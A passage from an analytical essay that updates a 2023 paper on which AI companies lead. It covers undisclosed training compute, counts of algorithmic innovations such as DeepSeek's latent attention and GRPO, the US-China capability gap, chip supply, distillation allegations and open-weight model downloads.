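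The expectation has not been a reliable guide to later years. In May 2025 Epoch AI repeated a version of it, judging that the largest models of any period would probably be publicly known. That may well be true of the models, since companies want to sell them, but their compute figures are harder to find. Epoch had figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023. By the end of 2025 it had none for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, the flagships of the three leading companies.

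Nobody can now repeat the 2023 comparison for the companies that matter most. In May 2025, Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a conservative case of 10 and an aggressive case of 80. Anthropic's statement suggests that 30 is too high, but nobody can check that figure either without numbers from the other developers.

McCandlish gives competition as the reason for the secrecy, and he admits that publishing Anthropic's figures will hurt the company somewhat. The laboratories have begun to release other kinds of data instead. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in response. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers also report how they divide their compute among uses. None of this gives the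 size of a particular model's training run, which the 2023 ranking depended on.

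## Algorithmic innovations, Chinese developers and open-weight models

The last measure in *Who is leading in AI?* concerns whose techniques were used in large language models. It is the paper's most original measure but also its least robust.

### How the authors counted innovations

"Who is leading in AI?" takes its techniques from a 2023 survey of large language models. Twenty-six of them first appeared in a paper from a company and were used in at least one of the ten largest documented models. Each model that uses a technique counts as one adoption of it.

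| Company | Innovations | Adoptions across ten models | Adoptions per innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (without DeepMind) | 14 | 55 | 3.9 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 | 4.3 |

"Who is leading in AI?" favors adoptions over a plain count of innovations because a technique has little influence until someone uses it. But the last column varies little between companies. Each company's techniques appeared in about four of the ten models on average, so the adoption count adds little information beyond the number of innovations, as the paper notes.

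Google's count of 14 innovations depends on how one divides ideas into items. Five of the 14 come from two papers. Three of those five are from the 2017 Transformer paper: the general architecture, its encoder-decoder form and a way of marking word positions. Counting papers instead of items would leave Google with 11, still far ahead of everyone else.

Second place is much less secure. OpenAI and Meta would have swapped ranks if the authors had left out "prompting for in-context learning" (putting worked examples of a task into the prompt), so this item must account for at least seven of OpenAI's 19 adoptions. The authors concede that some people will not regard it as an innovation. Meta's position is no more secure, because one of its three innovations is pre-normalisation (a change in where the network rescales its numbers), which Nvidia's researchers had traced to OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's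 BERT instead.

The choice of models also affects the ranking. The paper left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for lack of information, so none of its ten models came from OpenAI, while two came from Meta and three from DeepMind. Companies got credit for using their own techniques, so OpenAI had fewer chances to score. Google would still rank first under any reasonable change to the method, but the order of OpenAI and Meta is close to arbitrary.

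Chinese companies also accounted for a small part of the list. Baidu and Nvidia developed mixed-precision training, which saves time and memory by doing most of the arithmetic with numbers stored in fewer bits. Zhuiyi, a little-known company in Shenzhen, developed rotary position embeddings, now a standard way to represent each word's position in a language model.

### What DeepSeek added

DeepSeek, which started in 2023, has since contributed two techniques that would belong on an updated list.

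The first is multi-head latent attention. As a language model writes, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier piece of text and reuses them at each step. In a long conversation, these numbers can fill much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's method compresses each piece's keys and values into one shorter list of numbers, so the same chips can handle longer texts or more users.

The second, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a method of reinforcement learning. The model produces a group of answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training compares each answer with the rest of its group:

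advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. The usual method before GRPO trained a second network to predict the expected score. DeepSeek replaced that network with the group average, which saves a good deal of computation.

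Other developers adopted DeepSeek's latent attention and GRPO. According to their own technical reports, Moonshot used latent attention in Kimi K2, Alibaba used GRPO for Qwen3, and the French company Mistral used a modified GRPO for its Magistral models. Nobody outside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic knows whether their leading models use either technique. Repeating the 2023 analysis today would therefore mean relying mostly on models from Chinese and other open developers, which would overstate DeepSeek's influence.

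Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that many of the most important innovations still came from companies with a lot of compute. The main example since 2023 is OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3. OpenAI showed that such models worked before DeepSeek made them cheaper to train and run.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The large Chinese companies in the 2023 paper were Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Alibaba and SenseTime. Alibaba has remained among China's leading AI developers, but much of the later progress came from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded too recently to appear in the paper's publication counts.

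American companies have made every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023. According to Epoch AI data that run to about the end of 2025, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 in a later Epoch AI table. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, in November 2025, so the lag was slightly shorter than the average but within the earlier range.

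Press reports suggest that China is catching up much faster. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at a record low of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%.

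Percentages like these are hard to interpret because they depend heavily on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, DeepSeek scored 90%, about 6% lower than GPT-5.5's 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, it scored 44%, more than 40% lower than GPT-5.5's 78%. As models approach full marks on a public test, the percentage gap shrinks whether or not the weaker model has caught up.

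On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released two months earlier, but on those CAISI chose, it performed similarly to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the comparison, so its result deserves some suspicion. But its eight-month estimate of the gap is more believable than DeepSeek's two-month one, because CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

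Later tests of particular skills also show open-weight models behind closed ones. In October 2026 the best open-weight model at hacking tasks was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* places six to seven months behind the closed frontier. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly below the newest American models at cyber tasks, although headlines at its release in July had reported frontier-level results.

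A lag of four to eight months, depending on the skill, is therefore a fair estimate for 2026. Chinese companies have done impressively to keep pace with a fast-moving frontier, but there is no good evidence that they have closed most of the gap.

### Did Chinese companies scale up their compute?

"Who is leading in AI?" suggested that Chinese industry could quickly scale up its compute. Epoch AI estimates that most well-known Chinese models used less compute than GPT-4, which dates from early 2023. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, used 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table lists some later models, with two closed American models and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b for comparison. The ECI scores are from May 2026 and differ slightly from earlier ones because Epoch recalculates them periodically.

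| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated (DeepSeek) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 144.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

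By a speculative estimate, Qwen3-Max used over four times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 had nine months earlier, so some scaling did happen. Even by that estimate, xAI's Grok 4 used 33 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max.

The shortage of chips explains most of this. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch also estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. China's total would then be about two million H100-equivalents, not much more than OpenAI had alone.

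"Who is leading in AI?" discusses Chinese compute without mentioning that the US had begun restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a year before the paper came out. This was the largest omission in the paper's argument about China.

Domestic production has not made up the shortfall. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, made about 800,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its projected output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps a chip supplied with data, currently limits Huawei's production. If it could use only Chinese-made memory, its share could stay around 1% through 2028.

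In mid-2025, Blablová and Rahman calculated in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that the best Chinese chip had come within a factor of three of Nvidia's best, from more than ten in 2018. By 2026, the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's flagship chips was nearly sevenfold, though part of the change comes from the two comparisons using different number formats. Blablová and Rahman also found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western chips. They expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips, partly because Huawei's software was unstable and poorly documented.

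American policy could again change Chinese companies' access to compute. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to approve sales to China of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, describes as the most powerful AI chip it had ever cleared for that market. So far, Chinese companies have scaled up their compute, but not nearly fast enough to catch the American leaders.

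### Talent, efficiency or copying?

Cottier and his co-authors doubted whether more compute would make up for a shortage of talent in China. Chinese companies turned out to be short of compute instead, but they made up for much of that shortage in other ways. The updated DeepSeek-R1, released three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched it with about an eighth of the estimated training compute. Anthropic has since said that outside estimates for its models tend to be too high, so the true gap in compute may be smaller, but it is unlikely to disappear.

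The talent gap may never have been large. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of DeepSeek's researchers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. These researchers built a model close to the frontier with only Chinese training. This is strong evidence against the idea that Chinese companies lacked capable researchers, but DeepSeek is unusually selective, so it is weak evidence about the average researcher at Baidu or Tencent.

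American companies have an advantage in hiring. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while those at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. Epoch AI also notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A gap of this kind may well exist at the very top, but citations per author were a poor way to measure it.

Another explanation is efficiency. Companies with few chips have a strong reason to use them well, and latent attention and GRPO both save computation. But American companies can read DeepSeek's papers and use the same methods. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came within two points of the updated R1 on the ECI with only slightly more compute. By August 2025, Chinese developers were not the only ones who could train models at this level with so little compute, and they may never have been.

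Copying is a better explanation because it mainly helps whoever is behind. A developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them, which the industry loosely calls distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, of doing this with Claude. The amounts of text involved are modest. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using about 800,000 examples of some 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) each, or about four billion tokens in total. MiniMax allegedly had at least ten million exchanges with Claude, which would come to 100 billion tokens if each averaged 10,000 tokens.

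Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability, but less as the student model gets smaller. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a company needs several-fold, but probably not by enough to make up for the tenfold gap between many Chinese developers and the leaders. It also warns that distilled models may do well on familiar benchmarks and worse elsewhere. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results fit that pattern, but ordinary tuning to public tests would produce the same pattern, and CAISI's scores can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

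The most likely explanation for Chinese companies' progress is a mix of able researchers, careful engineering and substantial learning from American models, whether through their outputs or through published ideas. The more these companies rely on copying, the harder it will be for them to move ahead, since a developer cannot distil a model that does not exist yet. American labs can also choose not to release their strongest models.

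### What open weights change

So far, "leading" has meant having the best model. A company can also lead by making the model that others build on, which the 2023 paper did not measure directly. Its closest measure, the innovation count, covers published ideas rather than finished models.

Developers distribute most open models through one website, Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the site's full download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads, so ranking developers by downloads would have given the same three leaders as Epoch AI's paper. Their share then fell steeply.

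| Source of the model | Share of all downloads | Share for models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| Users with no affiliation | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |

Longpre and colleagues counted one download per user per day and ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. By this count, China's lead among newer models is narrow, and individuals and online groups account for more downloads than either country. But many of those groups only repackage a company's model, so the table understates how much the original developers matter.

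*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found a far larger Chinese lead. It tracked about 1,500 language models and credited each to the country of the organisation that released it. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American ones 723 million and European ones, mainly Mistral's, 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million, about four fifths of the Chinese total.

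Downloads measure use only roughly. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts as one download, while an automated test may fetch the same small model thousands of times. Models with under ten billion parameters made up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and Qwen's lead comes largely from models of that size. But Chinese models also lead among those developers choose to adapt. In February 2026, 70% of newly adapted models started from a Chinese one, up from 10% in November 2023.

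Meta lost the most from this shift. The share of new adaptations built on its Llama models fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11% by February 2026. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was available only through the company's own service. Alibaba, the leading developer of open models, has also kept its strongest models closed.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by three months on average. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both estimates may slightly understate the lag, because developers of open models tune them to benchmarks. The strongest open models are mostly Chinese, so this is largely the same gap as the one between the US and China. The main open releases of 2026 include DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all from Chinese developers. American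 companies still release open models, such as Google's Gemma 4.

For many users, price matters more than a delay of a few months. Access to Moonshot's K3 costs much less than access to the premium models it competes with, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Despite the popularity of Chinese models, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert expects Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding trouble first, possibly before the end of 2026, and the effects on their models to show three to nine months later.
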